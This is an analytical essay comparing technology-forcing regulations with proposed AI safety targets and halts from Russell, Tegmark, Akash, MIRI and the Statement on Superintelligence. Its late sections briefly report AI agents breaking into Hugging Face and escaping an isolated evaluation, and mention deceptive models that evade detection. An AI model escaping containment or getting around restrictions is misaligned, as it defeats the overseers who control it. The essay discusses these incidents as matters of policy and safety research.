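In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court told the EPA administrator to reconsider his refusal to delay the emission standards. Wrongly granting a delay would make the air somewhat dirtier for a year, while wrongly refusing one might force a large manufacturer to stop production and lay off its workers. The judges thought the wrong refusal would do more damage, so they required the EPA to show that its prediction that manufacturers could meet the standards was reliable, which in effect moved part of the burden of proof back to the regulator.

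Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year but set interim limits strict enough to make most companies fit catalytic converters anyway. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that almost all carmakers installed them for 1975 and switched to a more advanced type between 1979 and 1981, at significant cost both times. The EPA and Congress postponed the final limits several more times.

| Pollutant | Limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
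|---|---|---|---|
| Unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

The manufacturers correctly said they could not meet the limits by 1975, but their prediction that the law would end car production was wrong, partly because officials never enforced the original deadlines. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970. If the deadlines had been absolute, Congress would have had to choose between closing the car industry and changing the law. It changed the law even without facing that choice.

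### Is impossibility a defence?

The same Act covered power stations, and one company, Union Electric, asked the courts to excuse it from compliance altogether. Missouri had limited sulfur dioxide around St. Louis, where Union Electric ran three coal-fired plants. The company obtained one-year exemptions, called variances, from state and county officials. In May 1974 the EPA notified the company that its plants were breaking the limits. Union Electric replied that economic and technical problems made compliance impossible.

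In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that infeasibility was no reason to overturn the state's plan. Congress had told the EPA to approve any plan that met eight criteria, and feasibility was not among them. The justices quoted Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the bill, as saying that industries might have "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time". A Senate committee had said more bluntly that existing polluters should meet the standard or shut down.

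In a footnote, the justices added that no such plan is literally infeasible, since a polluter can always shut down. By that reasoning, a regulator may lawfully, in effect, ban a particular plant, as long as the legislature intended to run that risk.

But the Court stressed that a plant unable to comply would not necessarily have to close. The company could ask the state for a variance. A governor could seek a two-year extension from the EPA, or a one-year postponement if the plant was essential to public health or national security. The EPA could set a "reasonable" date for compliance even after finding a violation. Union Electric lost the case, but its plants continued to burn coal for decades.

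In *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments*, Kramer described the strategy as "all-or-nothing" for such plants and asked whether Congress had made a tactical retreat in 1977. Congress had been willing to threaten closures, but when the time came to carry out the threat, it moved the deadline for meeting the national air standards to 1982, and to 1987 for some areas with severe smog or carbon monoxide.

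### Waiting for a waste repository

California restricted nuclear power in 1976 without setting a deadline. The state's Energy Commission could not approve another nuclear plant until it found that a "demonstrated technology or means" existed for permanently disposing of high-level waste. A federal agency also had to have approved the method, and the legislature could still reject the commission's finding.

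Two utilities sued, and the trial court found that the law made further investment in nuclear plants an unreasonable risk and that the companies would revive their plans if it were struck down. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), but only because California said its reasons were economic: without a permanent site, used fuel would fill the storage pools, and utilities might have to shut down reactors or pay unpredictable sums to keep them running.

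The justices said a state moratorium based on safety would have been void because Congress had left nuclear safety to the federal government. They accepted California's economic explanation without trying to establish whether it was the state's true motive, and noted that a state could stop new plants anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds.

The utilities could not meet the condition themselves, because only the federal government could approve a disposal method. In a 1982 law, the government promised to start taking the waste by January 1998. *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*, by the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes what followed. The government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 2002, Nevada fought the decision, and Congress withdrew the money in 2011. Utilities have won billions of dollars in damages for the missed date, but these come from a general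 federal fund, not the budget of the Energy Department, which was supposed to take the waste.

The obstacle is mostly political, since Finland has built a deep repository for the same kind of nuclear waste. But California's condition requires an American solution, and nobody has met that condition in 50 years (Penn, 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*).

Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill in 2026 to exempt reactors whose designs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed from the 1976 condition. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reports that legislators reduced it to a study shortly before its first hearing. Governor Newsom signed that version, according to the 30 September announcement *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (Governor of California, 2026).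 The state will assess the potential for new reactors, but the condition remains in force.

People disagree about whether such a condition serves its purpose. Haakon Williams, who runs an environmental group that opposed Calderon's bill, told Davis Vanguard that the country is "hardly any closer" to a solution than in 1976. He sees this as a reason to keep the moratorium, since the danger that justified it remains. New Jersey officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Their state also required a federally approved disposal method, which it called an outdated standard "that cannot be met" and a "de facto moratorium". Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the requirement's repeal on 8 April 2026, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Gov. Sherrill Signs Law Lifting Moratorium on Nuclear Development* (2026). The state may now approve a plant that stores its waste safely,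 without waiting for permanent disposal.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts 16 states that have restricted new nuclear plants since the 1970s. A 2006 memo for the Wisconsin Legislature found that only Minnesota banned them outright, while at least 13 states required officials to make specific findings first, mostly about used fuel. Four states had fully repealed their restrictions by 2024, and Illinois and New Jersey followed in 2026. No state has lifted a waste condition because it was met, since the country still has no permanent site for used fuel.

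It is harder to say how many reactors the conditions prevented. San Diego's utility dropped its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after legislators declined to exempt it from the conditions. But utilities in states without such a law also cancelled nearly all the reactors they had ordered after 1973, so California would probably have built few of its planned reactors anyway.

### A mine that had never polluted

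Supporters of Wisconsin's 1998 mining law called it "Prove It First". It applied to mines in sulfide ore, which can produce acid when exposed to air and water. Before granting a permit, the state had to verify that a similar mine in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years without polluting water through acid or heavy metals. It also had to verify that a similar mine had been closed for ten years without causing such pollution.

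The condition was unusually specific, and an applicant could meet it without taking any risk in Wisconsin. But it depended on what other companies had done elsewhere, often decades earlier and with older methods. An engineer with a better design could not use that design to qualify until someone had built such a mine in another state, run it for ten years, closed it and waited ten more.

The law's immediate target was a proposed zinc and copper mine near Crandon. The developer nominated mines it believed qualified but never obtained a permit, and two Native American tribes bought the site in 2003. Mining companies considered the law a ban, and even many of its supporters called it the mining moratorium.

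Governor Scott Walker signed the repeal in December 2017. Its backers pointed to the Flambeau mine in northern Wisconsin, which had operated for four years in the 1990s, too short a time to satisfy the law. Environmental groups disputed that the mine had a clean record and had sued over metals in a nearby stream. The repeal took effect in July 2018, and by 2025 companies had drilled for copper and gold but had not opened a new metal mine. Some of the mining that the law appeared to prevent may have been unprofitable or unpopular anyway.

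### No cancer risk, however small

Under the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, officials could not approve any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals when eaten. Chemists at the time could detect many substances only at a few parts per million. As their instruments improved, they found traces thousands of times smaller, and the zero limit applied to those too.

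Regulators tried to make one. In the 1980s the FDA wanted to permit two cosmetic dyes, which came under a matching clause for colour additives. It estimated a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in nine million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If everyone now alive used the orange dye for a lifetime, the expected number of cancers would be below one:

8,200,000,000 × 1/19,000,000,000 ≈ 0.43

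A federal appeals court struck down the approvals in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The judges accepted that the risks were trivial but held that Congress had made no exception for them. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Farmers and food companies warned that the EPA would have to withdraw dozens of useful pesticides, some of them safer than their substitutes.

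Congress responded in 1996 by taking pesticide residues out of the clause. The new test was a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, which the House committee understood to mean a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million. Congress had replaced an unattainable standard of zero risk with an easier one that was close to a numerical safety target.

The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew permission to use Red No. 3 in food because it had caused tumours in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism behind the tumours did not operate in humans. But the clause never stopped the food industry, because it banned individual substances and manufacturers could usually find others. Where they could not, Congress sometimes intervened. When the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress blocked the ban within months and required a warning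 label instead.

### Pistols that mark their cartridges

In California, gunmakers could keep selling old pistol models while refusing to meet a standard for new ones. A 2007 law required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp microscopic characters onto each cartridge case when fired, so that police could trace a gun from cases left at a crime scene. The rule was to take effect once the state's Department of Justice certified that patents did not stop more than one company from using the technology, which it did in May 2013. The certification did not establish that the stamping would work reliably.

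An inventor had demonstrated the technique on individual guns, but the industry said that no manufacturer could meet the law's requirement to mark each cartridge case in two places. No company brought a compliant pistol to market. Trade groups sued, citing a rule in the state's civil code that the law never requires impossibilities.

In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. State of California* (2018), the state supreme court held that judges may use the maxim to interpret a law but not to strike one down. Impossibility may sometimes excuse a person from complying, if the legislature would have wanted that. The court did not decide whether microstamping was impossible. As in *Union Electric*, the companies had to take their complaint to the legislators who wrote the rule.

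For nearly a decade, California approved no new models of semiautomatic pistol. Shops could still sell hundreds of older models, so gunmakers lost some sales but kept much of the market. Any company that developed microstamping would also have angered customers who opposed it. The legislature reduced the requirement to one mark in 2020, but this had no effect. In March 2023 a federal judge suspended the rule, finding that it probably violated the constitutional right to bear arms. California let that part of the order take effect while it appealed, and new models soon went on sale. A later law would require microstamping again in 2028 if the state finds it viable.

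### A ban by delay

A regulator can also produce a de facto ban by not deciding, even without setting a hard standard. The European Union had a procedure for approving genetically modified (GM) crops, and companies had submitted the required evidence. Some crops had favourable opinions from the EU's own scientific committees. But in June 1999 five member states declared that they would block new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing. The EU granted no approvals between October 1998 and May 2004.

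The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops. The EU answered that there was no moratorium, only a series of individual delays, and that the science was still developing. In 2006 a WTO panel found that a general de facto moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay", which trade rules forbid. It found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops are safe. It accepted that a government may reject a product on good evidence, but not that a government may delay a decision simply because knowledge might improve.

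The ruling had little practical effect. The EU resumed approving GM products for import, but its farmers grow only one GM crop, a maize that the EU had approved before the moratorium. A 2015 law lets each EU country ban GM cultivation on its territory.

### Did safety rules stop American reactors?

Critics of strict targets often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulation killed. American reactors became far more expensive while regulators tightened the rules, but researchers disagree about how much of the increase the rules caused.

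Charles Komanoff, an energy economist who opposed nuclear power, gave critics some of their best evidence. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), he calculated that the real cost of building a nuclear plant rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, against 68% for coal. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to stricter safety requirements. He argued that as the number of reactors grew, each had to be safer to keep the total risk from growing. The physicist Bernard Cohen, who supported nuclear power, later estimated that what he called regulatory ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.

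Both men described the harm done by rules that changed during construction. A new requirement could force builders to tear out concrete or cables they had installed, while interest accumulated on billions of dollars of loans. Regulators also expected operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". Critics say this principle has no stopping point, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, a regulator can call another safety measure affordable.

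Evidence from other countries suggests that the rise in construction costs was not inevitable. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found much milder increases in many countries and falling costs in South Korea. Critics objected that the figures left out interest during construction, and that the South Korean figures came from the utility and were not independently audited. Even if the figures are right, South Korea differs from the United States in more than its safety rules, since one state-controlled company built similar plants in succession.

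*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined American costs item by item. Indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first, the reverse of what happens in most industries. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. However, some indirect costs may also come from regulation, since a supervisor who checks welds counts as an indirect cost but may be there because of a safety rule.

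Weak demand also hurt the nuclear industry. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until 1973, but growth then slowed sharply, just as interest rates rose. Utilities cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. Reactor projects can also go badly wrong after a regulator approves them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, about four years after the application, but they did not enter service until 2023 and 2024, at a cost of more than $30 billion. Builders had started with an incomplete design and received faulty parts, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt.

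Safety regulation made American reactors considerably more expensive, and unpredictable rule changes probably did more harm than any fixed limit on risk. The commission adopted its numerical goals only in 1986, long after orders for new reactors had stopped. So we can learn little about numerical targets in particular from the industry's decline, though it is fair evidence that regulators can raise costs a great deal without forbidding anything.

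The US government is now testing the critics' theory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation. That December, its staff completed the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, after about a year and a half. Opponents quoted by Davis Vanguard say the changes dismantle safety oversight and that hundreds of staff have left. No commercial plant licensed under the new timetable has been finished, so it is too early to tell whether faster approval makes reactors cheaper.

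### Why the results differed

| Law | Can officials measure compliance? | Known route? | Deadline? | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1970 | Yes | In outline | Yes, often extended | Carmakers | Met 5 to 18 years late |
| California reactors, 1976 | Partly | Yes, abroad | No | Federal government | Unmet and in force |
| Wisconsin mines, 1998 | Yes | Only through mines elsewhere | No | Applicants, using others' records | No permits; repealed 2017 |
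| Delaney Clause, 1958 | Yes | None for a carcinogen | No | Makers of substitutes | Substances banned; narrowed 1996 |
| California pistols, 2007 | Yes | Disputed | In force from 2013 | Gunmakers | No new models until 2023 |
| EU crop approvals, 1999 | No | Blocked | Officials missed it | EU governments | Approvals resumed 2004 |

A measurable condition alone did not lead to an invention in Wisconsin or under the Delaney Clause. The carmakers also had a rough idea of the technology and a strong reason to develop it. Unlike gunmakers, they could not keep selling their old models, and those that fitted converters could stay in an enormous market. Buyers paid most of the cost, and every competitor faced the same rule.

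In California, the utilities had a financial motive to see the condition met, but only the federal government could meet it. Officials in Washington gained little by finishing a nuclear waste repository and risked a fight with whichever state received it. A deadline might not have changed that, because the government had set itself a deadline of 1998 and missed it.

Deadlines helped most when officials could extend them for a company that was making progress. The EPA's interim limits for 1975 got catalytic converters into cars while engineers worked toward the final limits. None of the courts treated impossibility as enough to cancel a standard, so relief came mainly from regulators and legislators, who could consider the effects of a shutdown and grant more time. Officials' willingness to approve also matters. In the WTO case, the crop companies had supplied the evidence that the procedure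 required and still could not get an answer.

Carmakers also had a way to measure compliance. A laboratory could run a car on rollers, collect its exhaust and compare the result with the limit of 3.4 grams per mile, and engineers could learn from each failed test how far the car exceeded it. AI developers would have no comparable test under a rule that limits the yearly chance of human extinction.

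## Do the people who demand these targets accept that they would halt development?

Most people who demand these targets accept that the targets would halt development, at least of the systems they fear. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark both say that a developer who cannot show that its system is safe must wait until it can. Others ask for similar evidence but deny that they are asking for a ban. Russell also rejects the word "ban", though he accepts that development may stop, and he does research that he hopes will let it resume. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to halt the work openly, by treaty.

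### "Come back when you can"

Russell (2024) told AI safety researchers in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that AI companies say they cannot comply with any rule that requires a high-confidence statement about safety, and that such a rule would therefore let China take over the world. "This is not our problem," he said. He thinks the companies caused the difficulty themselves by choosing a technology about which nobody can make such statements.

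He compared them to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds giant birds rather than building aeroplanes. The birds eat their passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the FAA tells the breeders to come back when they can prove accidents will be very rare. Instead, the breeders lobby Congress to remove the rules.

Russell told the story again in January 2026, at a question session held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to a summary, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he paraphrased the companies as saying that governments are not allowed to set a limit on risk because the companies don't know how to meet any. He answered this argument "wouldn't go down too well" for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes.

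He is right that regulators in those industries turn away applicants with poor evidence, but they have also approved aircraft equipment and whole reactors without a reliable estimate of the probability of failure. The story of the birds also makes it seem that little is lost by waiting, because listeners know that aeroplanes work. AI has no proven alternative of that kind. Russell said in the 2024 talk that the technology he hopes will replace ChatGPT was "still some distance away".

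Russell would not set the same limit for every harm. At the January session he suggested that people might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month. By the rule of three, a developer could show that its system meets that limit after three months without a case, provided somebody could detect every case. Showing by the same rule that a system meets his limit on extinction would take 300 million years.

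In September 2026 Russell applied the argument to Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report of Russell's views in *The Guardian*, explains that Amodei compared his proposal to a Formula 1 safety car, which makes all the drivers slow down without stopping the race. Amodei wrote that pacing AI does not mean stopping training or technical progress. Russell objected that governments should certify AI systems as they certify new aircraft, even if that takes more than a year. He likened Amodei's approach to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year in the hope of finishing the tests in time.

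Russell preferred his own image of a barrier across the track. In the interview with NDTV that month, he contrasted it with marshals waving a flag to slow the cars, and said Amodei was really asking for the barrier. That fits poorly with Amodei's assurance that training would continue.

Russell told Sinha, in *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, that the halt "could be a very short moratorium", because anyone who developed safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could go ahead the next day. But the comparison with Boeing may make the wait sound more predictable than it is, because an aircraft manufacturer knows which tests it has to pass.

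Tegmark described a similar rule in the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. A company would have to make a convincing, quantitative case that its system would not cause the overthrow of the US government. If it could not, the regulator would reject the application. "Come back when you can," Tegmark said. Independent experts with no money at stake would judge the case.

He expects companies to compete to meet the standard, because whoever succeeds first will make a lot of money. By his rough estimate, the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on safety and clinical trials. Russell had earlier made a similar point about red lines, his term for behaviours that the law should forbid outright. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that they would give companies a "huge incentive" to design systems that comply, since a violation would put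 the company at risk.

Tegmark and Russell are both describing a technology-forcing rule. Carmakers responded to one by fitting catalytic converters, but chemists already understood how a converter worked. The two men are counting on AI companies to invent something nobody can yet describe in comparable detail.

In the meantime, Tegmark wants companies to keep building tools such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, under the ordinary rule that a company pays for the harm it causes. He told Ball that building superintelligence safely in 20 years would be much better than sprinting to build it in three.

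### A safety requirement or a ban?

People were already arguing about the word "ban" in April 2023, when Akash (2023) proposed in *Reframing the burden of proof* that AI companies should have to prove their models safe. Some people working on safety tests instead assumed that a model was safe if independent auditors found nothing dangerous in it. Akash wanted developers to supply the evidence and a government or government-approved body to review it.

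A reader of the post commented, "If you think that AI development should be banned, you should say that." Akash replied that requiring developers to show beyond a reasonable doubt that their models are safe "seems quite different" from banning development, and asked the reader to explain the connection.

The reader apologised for being blunt, then set out the objection in full in the discussion under *Reframing the burden of proof*. The requirement would make sense if people knew that some types of model were safe and wanted developers to show that they had built one of those. But nobody seemed to know what a proof of safety would look like. The reader asked whether any existing system could pass, and predicted three possible outcomes:

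1. Officials enforce the rule as written. Nobody can comply, so it is a full ban on AI development.
2. Officials accept a six-thousand-page "proof". Only large companies with compliance departments can then develop AI.
3. Officials ask for proof of something narrow, for example that a model will never produce a racial slur. Developers may manage that, but it has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

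In 2023, China relaxed a proposed AI rule that developers could not meet. Russell mentioned in a World Economic Forum podcast that year that some people read new Chinese regulations as a ban on large language models because of what they required. The April draft called for AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final version in July instead asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, which they could do, and Chinese companies opened chatbots to the public within weeks.

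In replies to other readers about what would count as evidence, Akash wrote that regulators should be flexible and that a developer might rely on how it trained a model as well as on tests of its behaviour. The post suggested full or nearly full understanding of a model's decision-making as one possible criterion. But Akash admitted that nobody had concrete answers yet, and wanted society to err on the side of caution until companies developed convincing tests.

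Another reader preferred the term "burden of evidence". A company might meet this burden by reporting that it had put a certain amount of work into attacking its own model and found no problems. Companies could comply immediately, but finding no problems in limited testing shows very little about the risk of rare disasters.

The objection is sound against the standard Akash proposed. If developers must remove all reasonable doubt and none of them can, the rule is a de facto ban on development for now. Akash was also right that it differs from an outright ban, because a developer who found the required evidence could proceed.

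*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper Akash Wasil later wrote with several colleagues, restates the demand as a requirement that developers show their activities keep risks below an acceptable threshold, as manufacturers do in other high-risk industries. This gives "safe" a clearer meaning, but whether anyone can comply still depends on the threshold and on how regulators want developers to show they meet it.

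### A halt by treaty

Nobody needs to tell MIRI's researchers to call a halt a halt. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented a draft treaty of 16 articles intended to stop AI development before anyone reaches superintelligence. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce it. Under the draft:

- Countries would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, and monitor medium-sized ones.
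- They would move AI chips into facilities that the agency can inspect. The limit would be the equivalent of eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Scher priced at $200,000 to $300,000.
- The agency would track new chips from the factory. Scher estimated that about three factories in the world make the essential component.
- Countries would restrict AI research, because better algorithms could otherwise keep AI advancing on the chips that remain.

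People could still use existing models and run small experiments, provided that nobody had already trained a dangerous system. Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Nobody knows how much further AI can advance before it becomes superintelligent, so he would brake early. He also thinks researchers may need a long time to learn how to align AI (get it to pursue what people intend). He said some plans for American companies to race ahead of China leave only a couple of months for that.

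The treaty would be easier to enforce than a numerical safety target in one respect, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use but can't measure a yearly chance of extinction. But Scher admitted that inspectors would have trouble finding small data centres, and that governments might tamper with the monitoring chips. Verifying the ban on research is among the plan's weakest points. He called such a ban "only a little crazy", noting that the US government already forbids some kinds of research.

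Others want governments to act without waiting for a technical standard. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026) urges them to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

### Expecting the proof to arrive

Russell is more hopeful than MIRI's researchers that engineers can get past the barrier, but he expects them to need a different kind of AI. In the 2024 talk, he said companies build a system first and then try to make it safe, as if an alien spaceship had landed and people had to make its contents harmless. He wants engineers to design systems that are safe from the start.

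One of Russell's approaches is the assistance game, a mathematical problem in which a machine has to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to the person and to let itself be switched off. Russell reported that researchers had built a version for the video game Minecraft that works out what a player is trying to make and helps. He said that understanding real people, who are many and do not always act rationally, would take much more work.

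Russell also proposed formal oracles, systems that would only choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof or calculation. Such a system could report only what follows from the information people gave it, so it could not lie or manipulate anyone. He thought engineers could prove it safe fairly easily, and offered it as a third option if the choice came down to shutting AI down or "driving off the cliff". But a proof that the oracle reasons correctly would not limit everything people might do with it. A correct derivation of how to make a virus more contagious, for example, would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

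Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes a third project, for which Russell received a fellowship in 2022. He and two Berkeley colleagues are working on general-purpose AI that reasons with explicit knowledge, so that people can interpret the system and prove it safe. Guaranteed Safe AI would help with such proofs if its methods worked.

None of this offers much to a company that sells language models. In February 2026 Russell called training them on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He said papering over the problem would not fix it. If he is right, a company could meet his target only by starting again with another technology.

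### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known conditional prohibition contains no number at all. In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would not lift before there is:

1. broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and
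2. strong public buy-in.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, counted 32,214 signatories soon after publication. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, along with Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Mowshowitz also signed.

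In the institute's polling, 64% of people agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. If that figure comes from the same poll, it appears to include everyone who did not choose the status quo, not just the 64% who agreed with the Statement.

Meeting Russell's target would not automatically satisfy the Statement. Scientists might reject the developer's calculation, or the public might accept it and still not want superintelligence. Scientists could also agree that a system was safe enough while putting its risk at one in a million per year, a hundred times Russell's limit. The signatories have not committed to a particular level of risk. Mowshowitz wants the risk to be "very low", though not zero.

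Tegmark said that the Statement's vagueness was deliberate. He told Ball that people first agreed the law should forbid child pornography, and experts then worked out the definitions. He made the same argument online about child labour. The blogger Scott Alexander also defended the Statement as a way to establish a shared concern before anyone drafts a policy. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. An inspector can check a worker's age, but nobody has said how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would count them.

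### Can anyone learn safety without building the system?

Ball objected more to the condition for lifting the prohibition than to the prohibition itself. In an online exchange that Mowshowitz reports, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said never to build superintelligence. He was concerned about waiting until somebody had proved it safe, because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was a compromise with people like Ball.

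In the debate with Tegmark, Ball argued that speculation alone cannot show whether superintelligence is safe, and that researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. If the law forbids that until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, it prevents the experiments that might persuade them.

A rule that applies only to release largely avoids Ball's objection, because a company can build its system, test it and submit the results. The objection does apply to the Statement, which covers development, and to Russell's demand that governments ensure nobody can build the type of AI that people could lose control of. It applies even more strongly to a treaty that restricts AI research. Governments would have to let researchers keep working on alignment, and much of what makes an AI system easier to direct also makes it more useful.

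One answer open to proponents is that researchers can learn from weaker systems, as Tegmark and his students did when they measured how well one language model could oversee another. In the NDTV interview, Russell cited the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 as a case of lost control. Those agents were not superintelligent, yet investigators learned a good deal from them about how AI systems get around restrictions. But lessons from weaker systems may not carry over, because researchers may learn little about catching a deceptive model from testing one that cannot deceive them.

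Researchers can also rely on theory. Physicists did this when they asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no laws as reliable to reason from. Siméon Campos, an AI safety advocate, told Ball in the online exchange that developers can prove safety before they build. Russell went further in 2024, saying that systems designed to be safe would need no testing "if we do our job right". Mowshowitz doubts anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks people will have to settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

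The remaining answer is to license a few laboratories to do the experiments. Tegmark pointed out that biologists who study dangerous viruses need special facilities and prior approval, with four levels of precaution depending on the danger. Ball had foreseen this proposal and feared that the licensed group would become a monopoly, which is an argument about the effects of a halt. Licensing does answer his claim that the condition prevents the work needed to meet it, because somebody could still build and study the system. But the laboratory would have to contain what it built, and the agents that reached Hugging Face got out of an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. The signatories would also have to accept an exception to their prohibition on development.

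Ball prefers what he considers the usual American order, in which companies build a technology, people gain experience with it, courts deal with the harm and standards come later. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for fire and for cars, which existed long before seatbelt laws. He thinks it stops working once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many, and gave hydrogen bombs as an example.

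Ball's objection holds against a rule that forbids every relevant experiment, but not against one that allows theory, smaller systems and licensed research. Nobody knows, though, whether these would produce enough evidence to settle the question for superintelligence.

### Is the condition a pretext?

Some critics suspect that proponents want to stop AI permanently and attach a condition only to sound reasonable. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions, and called them an "excuse" to suppress AI more or less forever. One way to test this suspicion is to ask what evidence each proponent would accept.

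| Proponent | What would end the halt | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Proof that the yearly risk of extinction or loss of control is below one in 100 million | Whether he would keep to that number |
| Tegmark | A quantitative case that convinces independent experts | The acceptable risk, and who chooses the experts |
| Akash | Evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, such as a near-complete understanding of the model | Which tests would be enough |
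| Signatories of the Statement | Scientific consensus and public support | How much of each, and who measures it |

Russell gives the most precise answer, although he doesn't settle on one number. When Sinha asked him about a moratorium, he said that safe means "really, really safe" and wondered whether people would tolerate a failure probability of one in a million or one in a trillion, figures that differ by a factor of a million. A developer who had spent years getting below one in 100 million could fairly worry that Russell would then demand an even lower probability. Fixing the number in advance, as Kent advised physicists to do, would remove that worry.

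The charge that these targets amount to a ban mostly does not fit Russell. He has said that a safe system could go ahead tomorrow, described designs that he thinks could pass, and spent years working on them. He expects language models to fail, but a company could prove him wrong by producing evidence that its model meets the target.

Tegmark is harder to classify. He asked Ball for only "one very light requirement" to begin with, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. But he puts the chance of losing control at over 90% without regulation, and experts who shared that view would be very hard to convince. In his closing statement, he also raised objections to superintelligence that proof of controllability would not answer. He said that by definition nobody could earn money once it existed, and that people would depend on handouts from a government or a technology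 executive.

The signatories' motives vary in the same way. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was mainly worried about losing control, which he saw as a threat to national security. Others did not want workers to become economically useless, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. Better safety evidence might satisfy Mullen, but it would do little to persuade someone who objects on religious grounds. The second condition openly allows for such objections instead of presenting them as safety concerns. Under that condition, a company could persuade every scientist who signed and still not be allowed to build superintelligence.

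## How much AI work would such a rule stop?

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models could not meet a limit of one in 100 million per year, but makers of narrow tools probably could, so the rule would not stop all AI work. How much else it would stop depends on which systems it covers, when it applies, which harms it limits and who decides whether a developer has complied.

### Which systems the rule covers

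Legislators could define the covered systems by the computing power used to train them, by their abilities or by the harm they might cause. Koessler and colleagues compare these approaches. Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it early. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Abilities are a better measure, and an estimate of the risk itself would be better still if anyone could make one reliably.

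In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark said the law need not define superintelligence. It would instead apply to any system that "plausible experts" think could cause harm, and the company would then have to show that it won't. This would cover every large chatbot, because Russell, who is a plausible expert, considers training language models on vast amounts of text intrinsically unsafe.

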